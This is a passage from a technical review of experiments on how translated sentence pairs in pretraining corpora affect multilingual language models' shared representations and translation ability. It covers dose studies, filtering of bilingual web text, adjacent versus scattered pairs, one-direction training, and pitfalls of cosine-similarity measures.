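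The effect of both kinds of data depends on whether the languages share vocabulary. If they share tokens, the two terms of the loss are no longer separate, and adding translations may change little because the shared tokens have already tied the languages together. If they share no tokens and no sequence mixes the languages, translations would be the only direct link between them and should have their largest effect.

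Larger models are under less pressure to reuse parameters across languages, but Zhou and colleagues find that the geometries of separate models become easier to align as the models grow. A larger multilingual model could therefore score higher on CKA even if its representations of different languages are no closer to coinciding and knowledge transfers no better between those languages.

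## Models trained with different amounts of translated text

The most direct way to test the effect of translation pairs is to train several models on corpora that differ only in how many pairs they contain. When Leino and Tiedemann did this for English and Finnish, the number of pairs made almost no difference to how much the two languages shared inside the models. Shao and colleagues instead removed the translations that occur naturally in web text, and their models' translation scores fell by more than half. The two results are compatible because good translation depends on matching individual words, whereas Leino and Tiedemann compared whole sentences.

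### Four English–Finnish models

Leino and Tiedemann trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters each, with translated sentence pairs making up 0%, 1%, 2% and 5% of the training data. The English text came from FineWeb and the Finnish text from FineWeb2, two public collections of filtered web pages. Only about 20 billion Finnish tokens remained after they removed low-quality pages, so they used that text roughly twice to reach the 35 to 40 billion they needed. They took 65 million sentence pairs, about 4.5 billion tokens, from OPUS, a public archive of translations. The 5% model was therefore trained on each pair a little more than twice.

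Each training sequence contained only English web pages, only Finnish web pages or only translation pairs, so the pairs were the only planned opportunity for a model to use one language to predict the other. Leino and Tiedemann chose English and Finnish as a hard case because their grammars differ greatly. If models share representations between these two languages without pairs, they probably do so between more closely related languages too. However, English and Finnish do have anchor tokens in common.

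By the end of training the four models were hard to tell apart:

| Measure | 0% pairs | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest PWCCA score in any layer | about 0.7 | about 0.7 | about 0.7 | about 0.7 |
| Neurons that barely distinguish the languages | 50,716 | 50,719 | 51,051 | 50,696 |
| Neurons that detect Finnish (average precision of 0.9 or more) | 496 | 423 | 398 | 437 |
| Neurons that detect English (same threshold) | 317 | 274 | 243 | 279 |
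| Coherence of Finnish continuations of Finnish stories (1–4) | 2.90 | 2.92 | 2.99 | 3.03 |
| Coherence of Finnish continuations of English stories (1–4) | 2.32 | 2.23 | 2.34 | 2.46 |

Leino and Tiedemann began with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They averaged the hidden states for each of 997 English sentences and their Finnish translations, then plotted the averages along the top two directions. In the middle layers of all four models, the English and Finnish points overlapped heavily, which suggests that language was not the main source of variation there.

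Such an overlap is weak evidence, because it covers only two of 2,048 dimensions. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) examined 21 other models. In many of them, two directions held 98% of the variation at the layer where the languages seemed to mix most. In those layers, a classifier using only the leading directions identified a token's language no better than chance, while one using the remaining directions was right 96% to 99% of the time. Languages can therefore overlap in the leading directions even when the other directions clearly encode which language a token is in.

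PWCCA uses far more of the hidden state. On 20,000 sentence pairs, the score climbed steeply in the early middle layers, stayed near 0.7 until layer 22 and then dipped slightly. Shuffled pairs and an untrained model both scored far lower. The curves for the four models had the same shape and nearly the same peak. This is good evidence that English and Finnish representations can be aligned at every amount of translated text, but not that they already are.

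At the end of training, the only consistent difference between the models was in their number of language-specific neurons. Of the 132,096 neurons in each model, about 38% were close to useless for predicting a sentence's language, and that share did not depend on the amount of translated text. But the 0% model had more neurons that detect one language than any of the other three, at thresholds of 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95. The gap does not widen with more translated pairs, since the 5% model has more such neurons than the 2% model at nearly all of these thresholds. The tie-breaker account predicts this drop between no pairs and some pairs, with no trend afterwards. A single unusual run could produce the same pattern, and Leino and Tiedemann trained only one model per amount. They also doubt the measure, because after an early fall the number of language-specific neurons kept rising in all four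 models until the end of training.

The most informative experiment used control vectors, which are fixed vectors added to a model's hidden states to steer its output, in this case from English to Finnish. Leino and Tiedemann computed theirs from the hidden states of 997 sentence pairs and added it after every layer while the model continued 200 short English stories. A separate language model graded the continuations from 1 to 4, both for the quality of the Finnish and for coherence with the story. If meaning and language are largely separate in the hidden states, the continuations should still follow the story after the switch to Finnish.

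All four models switched to nearly perfect Finnish, with fluency scores between 3.68 and 3.71. In one English story, a woman called Kia, who dislikes mushrooms, discovers that the pasta sauce she has just enjoyed is mostly mushrooms. The 0% model continued the story in Finnish, writing that Kia was not alone in loving the dish and that other customers soon started talking about eating mushrooms. Its later layers must have used information from the English story to write related Finnish, although it had never trained on a translated pair. Some of that coherence could come from copying names, but to mention mushrooms, the model had to transfer the concept from English to Finnish.

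The 5% model wrote the most coherent continuations, but it was also the best at continuing Finnish stories without steering, so the relevant comparison is how much coherence each model loses when the story is in English. The 0% model loses 0.58 points and the 5% model 0.57, while the two models in between lose 0.69 and 0.65.

The amount of translated text mattered only early in training. During the first 20,000 of about 95,000 steps, the 5% model lost the least coherence and the 0% model lost the most. Leino and Tiedemann take this as a sign that translation pairs accelerate sharing between the languages. The difference may instead come from practice. Many of the pairs place a Finnish sentence after an English one, so the 5% model had often continued English text in Finnish, as the test requires, while the 0% model had hardly ever done so. The PWCCA results support this explanation, since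 PWCCA began to rise in the middle layers within 5,000 steps and showed no clear relation to the amount of translated text even then.

### Why cosine similarity was misleading

Leino and Tiedemann also measured the cosine similarity between the averaged states of 2,000 sentences and those of their translations. It rose quickly between layers 4 and 6, stayed high through the middle of the network and fell sharply after layer 22. The similarity between random English and Finnish sentences followed the same pattern, so the high similarity between translations is not by itself evidence of strong sharing.

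Unrelated sentences have similar hidden states because of anisotropy, the tendency of a model's hidden states to point in roughly the same direction. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although their second coordinates have opposite signs. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine similarity is −1. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) attributes some of this effect to outlier dimensions, coordinates with unusually large values that push every state in the same direction. It adds that removing anisotropy would not be enough to align two languages, because their states could still occupy mismatched regions.

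In real models the background similarity is very high. Holmström and colleagues found average cosines between random hidden states of 0.86 to 0.99 in the layers with the most sharing. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports values above 0.90 for unrelated questions in several models of the Qwen family, and corrects for them. If μ is the average cosine of unrelated inputs, the corrected score is

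(cos − μ) / (1 − μ),

so a cosine of 0.95 over a background of 0.90 shrinks to 0.5.

Leino and Tiedemann had a background of this kind, and translation pairs scored above random pairs in all four trained models. But an untrained model, whose parameters are still random, also had a clear gap between translations and random pairs. This undermines the comparison, because that model cannot have learned anything about meaning.

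Shared tokens are the likely reason. In an untrained model every token has a random vector, and random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are almost at right angles. If two sentences each have 12 different tokens and share k of them, the cosine between their average vectors is about k/12. An English sentence and its Finnish translation might share "Helsinki", "1952" and the full stop, which gives 0.25. Two unrelated sentences might share only the full stop, which gives 0.08. Each layer adds to the state it receives, so some of this similarity can survive training. The gap between translations and unrelated sentences in a trained model may therefore reflect shared names and numbers as well as meaning.

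Length distorts the measure further. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, treat each token's state as a vector common to all tokens plus random noise. Averaging over more tokens cancels more of the noise and leaves the common vector. For unrelated sentences of m and n tokens, the expected cosine is about

1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n)),

where ρ compares the size of the noise with that of the common vector. With ρ = 10, two unrelated sentences of 10 tokens have a cosine of 0.5, and two of 40 tokens have a cosine of 0.8. Since a long sentence usually has a long translation, matching sentences by meaning also matches them by length. In a collection with equal numbers of 10-token and 40-token sentences, translation pairs would average 0.65 and random pairs 0.64 even if the states contained no meaning at all. That gap is small, so shared tokens probably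 explain more of what Leino and Tiedemann observed.

The length effect is larger when researchers compare individual pairs or different languages. In Mistral-7B, the ratio of token counts alone explained 23% of the variation in cosine similarity between English sentences and their French translations, and 33% for German. Mitra and Kumar instead recommend CKA, which showed almost no dependence on length. But across the models of Holmström and colleagues, CKA was nearly unrelated to cross-lingual transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.14. The best predictor, at 0.90, was a score that counts how often a token's nearest neighbours belong to other languages. That comparison did not include PWCCA, Leino and Tiedemann's main geometric measure, so it is unclear how well PWCCA tracks transfer.

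### Removing the translations from web text

Shao and colleagues worked with English paired with German, Spanish or French, using 60 billion tokens of each language in a pair, and made four versions of each corpus:

- the web text as it was
- the same text without any bilingual documents
- the filtered text with the parallel documents put back
- the filtered text with the code-switched documents put back

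Each of the 12 models had 1.35 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on about 143 billion tokens. The parallel documents made up only about 0.3% of each corpus, less than a third of the smallest share of pairs in the Finnish experiment.

The models translated test sentences after five worked examples in the prompt. These are their BLEU scores:

| Direction | Web text | No bilingual documents | Parallel put back | Code-switched put back |
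|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 16.2 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 4.6 |
| German to English | 24.6 | 14.5 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| English to Spanish | 17.7 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 11.4 |
| Spanish to English | 21.4 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 16.0 |
| English to French | 25.4 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| French to English | 28.6 | 15.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |

Shao and colleagues report average translation scores of 22.3 for the model trained on the web text, 9.8 without bilingual documents, 20.2 with the parallel documents restored and 12.4 with the code-switched ones restored. The rows above give slightly higher averages for the three filtered versions (10.3, 21.2 and 13.8), but the pattern is the same. By the row averages, restoring the parallel documents, 0.3% of the text, recovered about nine-tenths of the lost translation ability.

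There were about five times as many code-switched documents, but they recovered much less on average, and their effect varied widely between languages. They had no effect on German, which had the most code-switched text. In the Spanish-to-English direction they raised the score from 8.3 to 16.0, recovering more than half of the loss caused by the filter. The category includes articles that quote foreign text and may well explain it in their main language, so some of these documents may contain informal translations.

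Chance could also account for some of the variation, because each version has only one model per language pair and translation scores can change a lot during training. One model in *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) scored 0.24 BLEU after 80 billion tokens and 14.23 after 120 billion. The evidence that parallel documents help is much stronger than the evidence for the smaller differences, since the benefit appears in all six directions and in three separately trained sets of models.

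A model with a low BLEU score can still have good representations. Shao and colleagues checked the language of 1,000 outputs that should have been German. The model trained on web text wrote German 87% of the time, and the model trained without bilingual documents did so only 44% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, the second model copied the English. It did this even with five examples to follow, so it seems not to have learned what translation is. A model could fail in this way even if its internal states for the two languages matched perfectly.

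The outputs that were in German were also worse, scoring 7.7 BLEU against 17.4. The researchers read 100 of them and found that the model usually kept the gist but lost details. For example, it left out "immediately" when translating a sentence saying that students should immediately receive a grant, and it changed "kids" to "family" in a description of a man as a hero to his kids.

Performance on tasks other than translation suffered less. In one question-answering test, the passage was in one language and the question and answer were in another. Scores fell from 30.4% to 27.5% without bilingual documents, and parallel documents raised them to 31.7%. In a similar test, the answer was in the language of the passage, so the model could copy it without translating. The filtered model did slightly better on this test than the model trained on web text, at 23.2% against 21.7%.

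Shao and colleagues also tested the four versions on inference, common sense and knowledge in each language, and found mostly small differences between them. These results add little, because many scores are close to what guessing would produce. On deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases, where guessing gives 50%, the models scored 48% to 56%. On difficult science questions, most with four options, they scored 23% to 30% outside English. If a model already scores near chance in French, removing translations could hardly lower its score. Each test also uses only one language, so a French score doesn't show whether the model learned the skill from French or English text.

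### Sentences match, words match less well

To look for internal differences, Shao and colleagues computed P@1 on the raw hidden states of models trained with and without bilingual documents, using 3,000 translated sentences and 2,000 word pairs from a bilingual dictionary.

| Layer | Sentences, web text | Sentences, no bilingual documents | Words, web text | Words, no bilingual documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
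| 0 | 1.7% | 1.8% | 5.8% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 60.6% | 55.9% | 40.7% | 19.7% |
| 12 | 93.7% | 92.5% | 68.7% | 55.1% |
| 23 | 81.2% | 79.4% | 25.5% | 18.4% |

Anisotropy distorts these figures less than it distorts average cosines, because a background similarity that raises all candidates equally does not change which one ranks first. Shared names and numbers cannot fully explain the figures, since the sentence score at layer 0 is below 2%.

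At layer 12, 92.5% of sentences were closest to their own translation in a model whose corpus had no bilingual documents. No map was fitted, so this is weak alignment, which is a stronger result than alignability. It also counts against the form of the tie-breaker account in which translations are necessary to fix the orientation of one language relative to the other, because sentences should then have failed to match. In these languages something else fixed the orientation, perhaps the many tokens that English shares with German, Spanish and French.

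Removing the bilingual documents halved the word score at layer 6 and lowered it by almost 14 points at layer 12. The sentence score fell by 4.7 points at layer 6 and 1.3 points at layer 12.

Part of the reason is statistical. Suppose a wrong candidate scores higher than a word's true translation once in 5,000 comparisons. Among 2,000 candidates, the true translation then ranks first about 67% of the time. If the error rate rises to one in 3,300, this falls to 55%. With normally distributed noise, this means the true translation's average lead over a wrong candidate has shrunk from 3.54 to 3.43 times the size of the noise. If a sentence is the average of nine words with independent errors, the noise is a third as large. The lead is then about 10.6 or 10.3 times the noise, and wrong candidates almost never score higher in either case. A loss of precision that lowers word accuracy by 12 points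 may therefore have no visible effect on sentence accuracy.

This cannot be the full explanation, because at layer 6 the sentence score was far below its ceiling and still fell only slightly. The model can probably also match sentences by their general content. If it places a report about a hockey game near other hockey reports in every language, it may find the right translation without distinguishing "kids" from "family". That would fit the translation errors, which kept the gist and dropped the detail.

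Shao and colleagues conclude that translation needs the word-level alignment that parallel documents provide. The conclusion is plausible, but they give no layer-by-layer figures for the models that had parallel documents put back. Those models translated well, and if their word scores also recovered, the evidence linking alignment to translation would be considerably stronger. Parallel documents might instead restore translation mainly by teaching the models to switch languages when asked. The results also cover only languages written in the Latin alphabet. Rooryck and colleagues trained small models on English, Dutch and Chinese and found that adding code-switched text aligned translations, especially across different scripts, so unaligned text may do less on its own where languages share few tokens.

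The Finnish experiment could hardly have detected a loss of word-level precision. Leino and Tiedemann averaged both the hidden states used for the principal components, cosines and PWCCA and the activity of each neuron over whole sentences, and coherence was graded on whole stories. Leino and Tiedemann did not measure translation quality, on which the 5% model would probably have had a large advantage if the results for German, Spanish and French carry over to Finnish.

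Together, the two experiments contradict the idea that sharing grows in proportion to the number of predictions that a translation improves. Sentence-level sharing did not grow at all between 0% and 5% pairs. Parallel text seems to add finer matching of words and the ability to translate, and in Shao and colleagues' models, parallel text making up 0.3% of the corpus was enough for most of the translation ability.

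### What a corpus with no pairs still contains

The web pages in Leino and Tiedemann's 0% corpus probably contain translations, a possibility they raise. At the rate Shao and colleagues found, 200 billion tokens would include about 600 million tokens of parallel documents, nearly a third as much as the pairs in the 1% corpus. The true figure is probably lower, since Finnish makes up only a fifth of the text. But even 60 million tokens would be equivalent to almost a million sentence pairs, so the similar results at all four doses do not rule out the tie-breaker account.

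Shao and colleagues' filter also leaves some translated text in the corpus. It removes a page that gives the same text in English and French, but if a website publishes the two versions on separate pages, each page is monolingual and both remain as scattered translations.

Scattered translations may be far more common in the Finnish experiment, because Leino and Tiedemann drew 5% of every corpus from the collections of sentence pairs. The 0% model apparently received these sentences separated from their translations. Its corpus has 5 billion more English tokens and 5 billion more Finnish tokens than the 5% corpus, which together match the 10 billion tokens that the 5% model received as pairs. Extra web pages would produce the same totals, so the counts fit this reading but do not prove it. If this reading is right, all four models, including the 0% model, trained on much the same translated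 sentences and differed in how many of them appeared next to their translations.

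## The same sentences placed side by side or scattered

When researchers filter translated pages out of a corpus, they remove both the translated sentences and their placement near the originals. Shao and colleagues' filter did this, and so did an earlier experiment on PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM could translate although nobody had deliberately trained it on translations. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched PaLM's training data and found more than 30 million sentence pairs between English and 44 other languages.

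They then trained small replicas of PaLM on samples of the same data, in which 0.5% of the training examples contained translations. Without those examples, the replica with 1 billion parameters scored 5.1 BLEU instead of 12.5 when translating from French, German, Spanish and Italian into English. Removing the rest of the bilingual text, which was twice as plentiful as the translations, lowered the score by only another 1.2 points. In a replica with 8 billion parameters, removing the translations lowered the score from 24.0 to 22.2.

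These results leave open whether a model needs a sentence and its translation side by side, or only needs both to be somewhere in the corpus.

### One set of translations, seven arrangements

Qorib and colleagues addressed this by rearranging the same translations. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on about 167 billion tokens each. Most of the text came from SlimPajama, a public collection in which 82% of the tokens are English, 0.19% Indonesian and 0.12% Chinese. They replaced some of this text with up to 4.5 billion tokens from translation collections, keeping the training length about the same. The translation collections hold 54.1 million English–Indonesian sentence pairs and 33.9 million English–Chinese pairs. A pair might read "Indonesian: Anjing itu tidur. English: The dog is asleep."

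The table gives BLEU scores for prompts without worked examples (zero-shot).

| Arrangement | Translation data in the corpus | Indonesian to English | English to Indonesian | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No translations | None added | 1.52 | 2.49 | 1.30 | 0.80 |
| Foreign half only | Indonesian and Chinese sentences without their English versions, spread through training | 5.92 | 2.38 | 3.72 | 0.81 |
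| Scattered | Both halves, but a random English sentence follows each foreign one | 14.69 | 1.98 | 4.50 | 1.01 |
| Adjacent throughout | Intact pairs, spread through training | 27.48 | 21.95 | 7.40 | 12.08 |
| Adjacent, first | Intact pairs at the start of training | 5.57 | 7.42 | 2.71 | 9.64 |
| Adjacent, last | Intact pairs at the end of training | 35.36 | 35.91 | 10.73 | 9.62 |
| One direction, last | Intact pairs at the end, in the tested direction only (a separate model for each column) | 41.91 | 44.19 | 16.10 | 28.51 |

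The best of these models come close to NLLB, a dedicated translation system of similar size, which scores 43.06 from Indonesian to English and 44.64 in the other direction.

Qorib and colleagues trained each model only once. Their significance tests account for the choice of test sentences but not for random variation between training runs, so the small differences in the table mean little. The gap between scattered and adjacent pairs is probably too large to be due to chance, at least for Indonesian.

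### What placement adds

Two models trained on the same sentences for the same length of time, one with translation pairs side by side throughout and the other with the sentences scattered. Placing the pairs side by side nearly doubled the score from Indonesian to English. From English to Indonesian, the model with adjacent pairs reached 21.95, while the scattered model could hardly translate at all.

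Scattered translations did help from Indonesian to English, raising the score from 5.92 with the foreign half alone to 14.69. Matching content in the two languages may have helped the model connect them, as the account of language as a clue to content predicts. But an English sentence follows every foreign one in the scattered corpus, so the model may instead have simply learned to produce English after Indonesian.

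Five worked examples in the prompt help to separate these explanations by showing which language to write. With them, the model trained on the foreign half rises to 9.75 and the scattered model falls to 13.90. The advantage of scattering shrinks from 8.8 points to 4.2, so habit probably accounts for part of the original advantage.

For Chinese, the scattered translations added almost nothing. They raised the score into English by only 0.8 points over the foreign half alone, and with five examples the scattered model did worse, at 2.69 against 4.25. Indonesian uses the Latin alphabet and shares many more tokens with English than Chinese does, so the result fits the idea that scattered translations need some other link between the languages to be useful. Two languages are weak evidence for this, though, because the Chinese pairs also differ from the Indonesian ones in size and subject matter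 (nearly half come from United Nations documents).

The test prompt uses the same language labels and layout as the training pairs, which gives an unfair advantage to models trained on intact pairs. Zero-shot scores are sensitive to such things. When Qorib and colleagues filtered out low-quality pairs, the zero-shot "adjacent, last" score from English to Chinese rose from 9.62 to 24.20, but the score with five examples hardly changed (32.61 and 32.28). But familiarity with the layout cannot explain the whole effect of placement. Five examples show the layout to every model, and from Indonesian to English they widened the gap between scattered and adjacent pairs from 12.8 points to 19.8.

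The scattered corpus may also train the model to ignore the foreign sentence, because it contains tens of millions of cases in which the English sentence after a foreign one is unrelated to it. A follow-up from the same group suggests that this could matter. In *OpenSeal*, Nguyen, Qorib and Ng (2026) continued training OLMo 2, an English-only model with 7 billion parameters, on translation pairs between English and ten other languages, including Thai, Tamil and Chinese. In a control run, they replaced the non-English half of every pair with unrelated text in the same language. The score for translation into English fell from 38.04 to 23.19, below the 30.15 of a model that continued on ordinary monolingual text. The control run had less text in the new languages than the monolingual run, so the mismatched pairs may not be the only cause. Still, the gap in the 2025 experiment may reflect some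 harm from placing unrelated sentences together as well as a benefit from placing translations together.

Qorib and colleagues also found signs of the placement effect in ordinary text. For each word in their test sentences, they checked whether the corpus without added pairs ever contained the word and its translation in the same 2,048-token stretch. Words that met this condition were translated correctly more often than equally frequent words that did not. The correlation may not be causal, because the words that web pages tend to print with a translation, such as names and technical terms, may be easier to translate anyway.

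### A corpus made entirely of translations

Huang and colleagues compared the two placements at a much larger scale. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on about 200 billion tokens of English web documents and their machine translations into French or Swahili. One model trained on sequences that joined each document to its translation. The other trained on the same documents drawn independently, so the translations were scattered through the corpus.

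The joined model was not reliably better at translating between English and French. It was ahead early in training, but then its scores swung up and down. At 200 billion tokens it scored 9.69 BLEU, while the model with separate documents scored 22.43.

These scores also depend heavily on the prompt. Huang and colleagues used two prompts that differ only in their labels, which are "English:" and "French:" in one and "English phrase:" and "French phrase:" in the other. One of their models, trained on separate documents and then briefly on joined ones, scored 9.42 with the shorter labels and 40.90 with the longer ones on the same English sentences. The joined documents in training began with the shorter labels, so perhaps the model learned to associate those labels with whole documents instead of single sentences.

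Another of their tests avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to write anything. It measures how well each model predicts two sentences of a French news story, once after the matching English passage and once after an unrelated English passage of the same length. After 120 billion tokens, the matching passage lowered the joined model's loss by 0.458 bits per byte of French text compared with the unrelated one, and it lowered the loss of the model trained on separate documents by 0.345. When the target was English, the reductions were 0.488 and 0.346. The model trained on separate documents got over 70% of the joined model's benefit in both directions, though it had seldom, if ever, seen a document together with its translation.

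Scattered translations worked much better here than they did for Indonesian and Chinese. One likely reason is that they made up the whole corpus here but under 3% of it in the earlier experiment. English and French also share many tokens. The effect also appeared between unrelated languages. In health documents, adding the matching English sentences lowered the separate-document model's loss by 0.372 nats per Swahili token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 0.686 for the joined model.

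To find out how the models use the translation, Huang and colleagues blocked attention from the French sentences to their English counterparts in the middle third of the layers. The loss rose by 0.40 nats per token in the model trained on separate documents and by 0.62 to 0.73 in the models trained on joined ones. Joining documents therefore seems to strengthen a mechanism that also develops without it, at least where the corpus contains a lot of translated content.

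### Tests other than translation

A model can get better at using a translation without getting better at using what it learned in another language. Qorib and colleagues tested common-sense reasoning with multiple-choice questions in each language, which is closer to a test of transfer. These are the average accuracies in per cent:

| Arrangement | English | Indonesian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
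| No translations | 50.44 | 49.92 | 46.88 |
| Foreign half only | 51.16 | 51.48 | 48.92 |
| Scattered | 50.64 | 51.41 | 48.27 |
| Adjacent throughout | 51.33 | 54.04 | 48.40 |
| Adjacent, first | 36.50 | 51.05 | 45.68 |
| Adjacent, last | 49.08 | 56.06 | 50.55 |

Placing the same sentences side by side instead of scattering them raised scores by 2.6 points in Indonesian and by almost nothing in Chinese. Both Indonesian tests offer two answers, so guessing scores 50%, and most of these models score barely higher. One of these tests has only 500 questions, so chance alone moves a score by about two points. On the Chinese inference test, where guessing scores 33%, no model scored above 35%.

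Placing the pairs last gave the best results in Indonesian and Chinese, but English scores were 1.4 points lower than with no pairs. The gain may come from recent exposure to the language as much as from the pairing. Qorib and colleagues did not train a model on only the non-English half of the pairs at the end of training, which would have shown whether the pairing itself mattered.

Huang and colleagues found that, on similar tests, joining translations in one document was not consistently better or worse than scattering them. Averaged over both languages of the pair, scores for the two placements never differed by more than 1.64 points for French or 1.44 for Swahili. Joined training also made a model worse at predicting text in a single language. The researchers suggest that this cancels the benefit of joining, because a model that has usually had a translation available in training is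 less prepared for a question asked in one language.

Adjacency gave a more consistent gain in experiments that used related articles instead of translations. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Language Adaption through Cross-lingual In-Context Pre-training*, paired Wikipedia articles on the same subject in English and one of six other languages. They continued training three multilingual models on either the paired articles in one window or the same articles mixed at random. Pairing did better in all 18 combinations of model and language, and the average gain for each model was between 1.3 and 2.1 points. The scores average seven tasks, one of them translation, so they do not measure transfer alone. But the result suggests that placing related text together helps even when the sentences do not correspond one to one.

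### Translations early in training

The model's ability to translate vanished once the pairs ran out, although Qorib and colleagues had expected that early pairs might give it a mapping between languages that it could use for the rest of training. The low scores for "adjacent, first" are the best that model reached, because for each run the researchers report the saved copy that did best on separate development sentences. This probably also explains the 36.50% score in English reasoning, since the saved copy must come from near the start of training, when the model had read little ordinary English.

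Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier skill during later training. After training on the sentence pairs, the model trained on more than 160 billion tokens that contained hardly any Indonesian or Chinese. Nothing in that text trained the model to keep the mapping between languages, and each update could overwrite it.

Later experiments suggest that the forgetting depends on what follows the translations. Nguyen and colleagues also compared placements in a smaller, 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which they trained on 10 billion more tokens. When the pairs came first, the model then trained on monolingual text in the same new languages, mixed with some English. It scored 20.85 BLEU into English, below the 26.55 of the model with the pairs last but well above the 14.50 of a model that had no pairs.

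Huang and colleagues even got better results by starting with translations side by side. A model trained on joined documents for 100 billion tokens and then on separate ones for 20 billion scored 34.03 BLEU on English and French, compared with 22.34 for the opposite order. For Swahili, the scores were 13.18 and 1.54. The later text was still half French or Swahili, so the model kept using both languages. The later stage was also far shorter than Qorib and colleagues' 160 billion tokens. Either difference could have prevented the forgetting.

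For English and French, both orders also beat training on one kind of sequence throughout. For Swahili, only the order that began with joined documents did. These comparisons are less trustworthy because the researchers gradually reduced the learning rate (which scales each parameter update) during the final 20 billion tokens of the two-stage runs but kept it constant in the other runs. Reducing the learning rate usually improves a model by itself.

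### Pairs in one direction only

The highest translation scores came from models whose pairs always ran in the same direction. Part of the advantage is practice, since such a model gets about twice as many pairs in its own direction. In the opposite direction these models failed completely:

| Pairs at the end of training | English to Indonesian | Indonesian to English |
|---|---|---|
| All directions | 35.91 | 35.36 |
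| English to Indonesian only | 44.19 | 0.07 |
| Indonesian to English only | 0.02 | 41.91 |
| None | 2.49 | 1.52 |

Five worked examples didn't solve the problem. The model trained from English to Indonesian still scored only 0.14 from Indonesian to English. Qorib and colleagues compare this to the reversal curse, the finding that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A.

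If the pairs had taught the model a neutral representation that it could encode either language into and decode either language from, it should have been able to translate in reverse with little or no extra training. Its failure to do so shows that a model can become good at translation by learning a one-way mapping from English states to Indonesian words, so a high BLEU score doesn't prove that the model has a neutral representation.

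It is harder to show that no such representation exists. The reverse scores are lower than those of a model that never trained on pairs, and missing shared states would not make a model worse than it was before. So the training must also have disrupted its behaviour, and Qorib and colleagues report that the output was often nonsense. In a corpus with English always first, unrelated text follows every Indonesian sentence, so a prompt that gives an Indonesian sentence and asks for its English version is unlike anything in those pairs. *Eliciting the Translation Ability of Large Language Models via Multilingual Finetuning* (2023) reports a related problem in a multilingual model fine-tuned on 16 translation directions, which often wrote in the wrong language when asked to translate in reverse.

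Kondo, Utsuro and Nagata (2024), in *Enhancing Translation Accuracy of Large Language Models through Continual Pre-Training*, largely remove this objection. They continued training a 3.8-billion-parameter Japanese–English model on 20.8 million sentence pairs, then fine-tuned it on about 15,000 professional translations for each direction. The fine-tuning shows the model what the task is and which language to write. In Japanese-to-English translation, the model trained on pairs in that direction scored 17.0 BLEU, while the model trained on English-to-Japanese pairs scored 7.8. A model trained on the same sentences in separate monolingual blocks scored 7.9, so pairs in the wrong direction helped no more than scattered sentences. Splitting the pairs evenly between the two directions gave 15.9, nearly as much as using only Japanese-to-English pairs.

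Larger models that can already translate behave differently. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama 2, a mostly English model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,024 translations in a single direction. After training only from German to English, the model translated from every tested language into English almost as well as a model fine-tuned on ten directions. Performance dropped most when the model was trained to translate into English and tested on translating out of it, and it often just repeated the source sentence. Since 32 examples were enough to make Llama 2 a competent translator, the fine-tuning probably drew on abilities from pretraining rather than creating a new mapping. The one-way result therefore applies to models that learn to translate mainly from the pairs themselves.

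The direction of the training pairs determined which way a model could translate but made almost no difference to its score on Indonesian reasoning. The model trained only from Indonesian to English scored 55.87%, and the one trained only from English to Indonesian scored 55.34%. The two models trained only on Chinese pairs scored about 50%. Both Indonesian models were trained on the same Indonesian text, which may be all that mattered. Alternatively, the pairs may have improved the model's grasp of Indonesian in a way that reverse translation doesn't measure.

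Measuring hidden states could help decide between these interpretations, but Qorib and colleagues did not do so. Leino and Tiedemann did, and their sentence-level measures barely changed with the number of adjacent pairs, although adjacency had a large effect on translation in the Indonesian and Japanese experiments.

Nguyen and colleagues examined their 7-billion-parameter models with the logit lens, which treats the hidden state at an intermediate layer as if it were the final one and reads off the words it would predict. On a Chinese fill-in-the-blank task, English words were more probable in the last few layers of the model trained on translation pairs than in the model trained on monolingual text. They suggest this may indicate stronger transfer from English. However, a state that favours English words is not neutral between languages, and the comparison covers one task in one language.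 It also compares pairs with monolingual text, so it can't separate the effect of placing translations side by side from the effect of having them in the corpus at all.

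## Copied and artificial languages

Experiments on natural languages can't fully isolate the effect of translations. Web text already contains translations, English shares tokens with French and even Finnish, and text in any two languages differs in grammar and subject matter as well as vocabulary. Researchers avoid these problems by copying a language. They take ordinary English text and write some of it in a second set of symbols, so that only the tokens differ.

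If the vocabulary has V tokens, the copy of token t is token t + V. With V = 50,000, the copy of "dog" (token 312) is token 50,312. The model starts with unrelated random vectors for the two tokens, and nothing in its input connects them. Every sentence has an exact translation in the other copy, and the researcher decides whether the corpus includes it. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) treat copies as a rough upper bound on how much a model will share representations between real languages with no tokens in common. A model that shares nothing between two copies of English is unlikely to share much between English and Arabic unaided.

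### Early results with masked models

The first experiments with copied languages suggested that models can transfer between languages without translations or shared tokens. *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* shifted the code of every character in English Wikipedia by a large constant to create "Fake-English", which shares no characters with any real language. A masked model was trained on English and Fake-English, then on natural language inference using only Fake-English examples. It scored 78.0% on Fake-English and 77.5% on ordinary English. Replacing English with Fake-English also only slightly reduced transfer accuracy to real languages, from 72.3% to 70.9% in Spanish and from 60.1% to 59.6% in Hindi.

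Transfer depended on structure. Shuffling the words within the training sentences lowered accuracy from 70.9% to 62.5% for Spanish and from 59.6% to 43.1% for Hindi. When the other language consisted of random words drawn at their natural frequencies, accuracy fell to about 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

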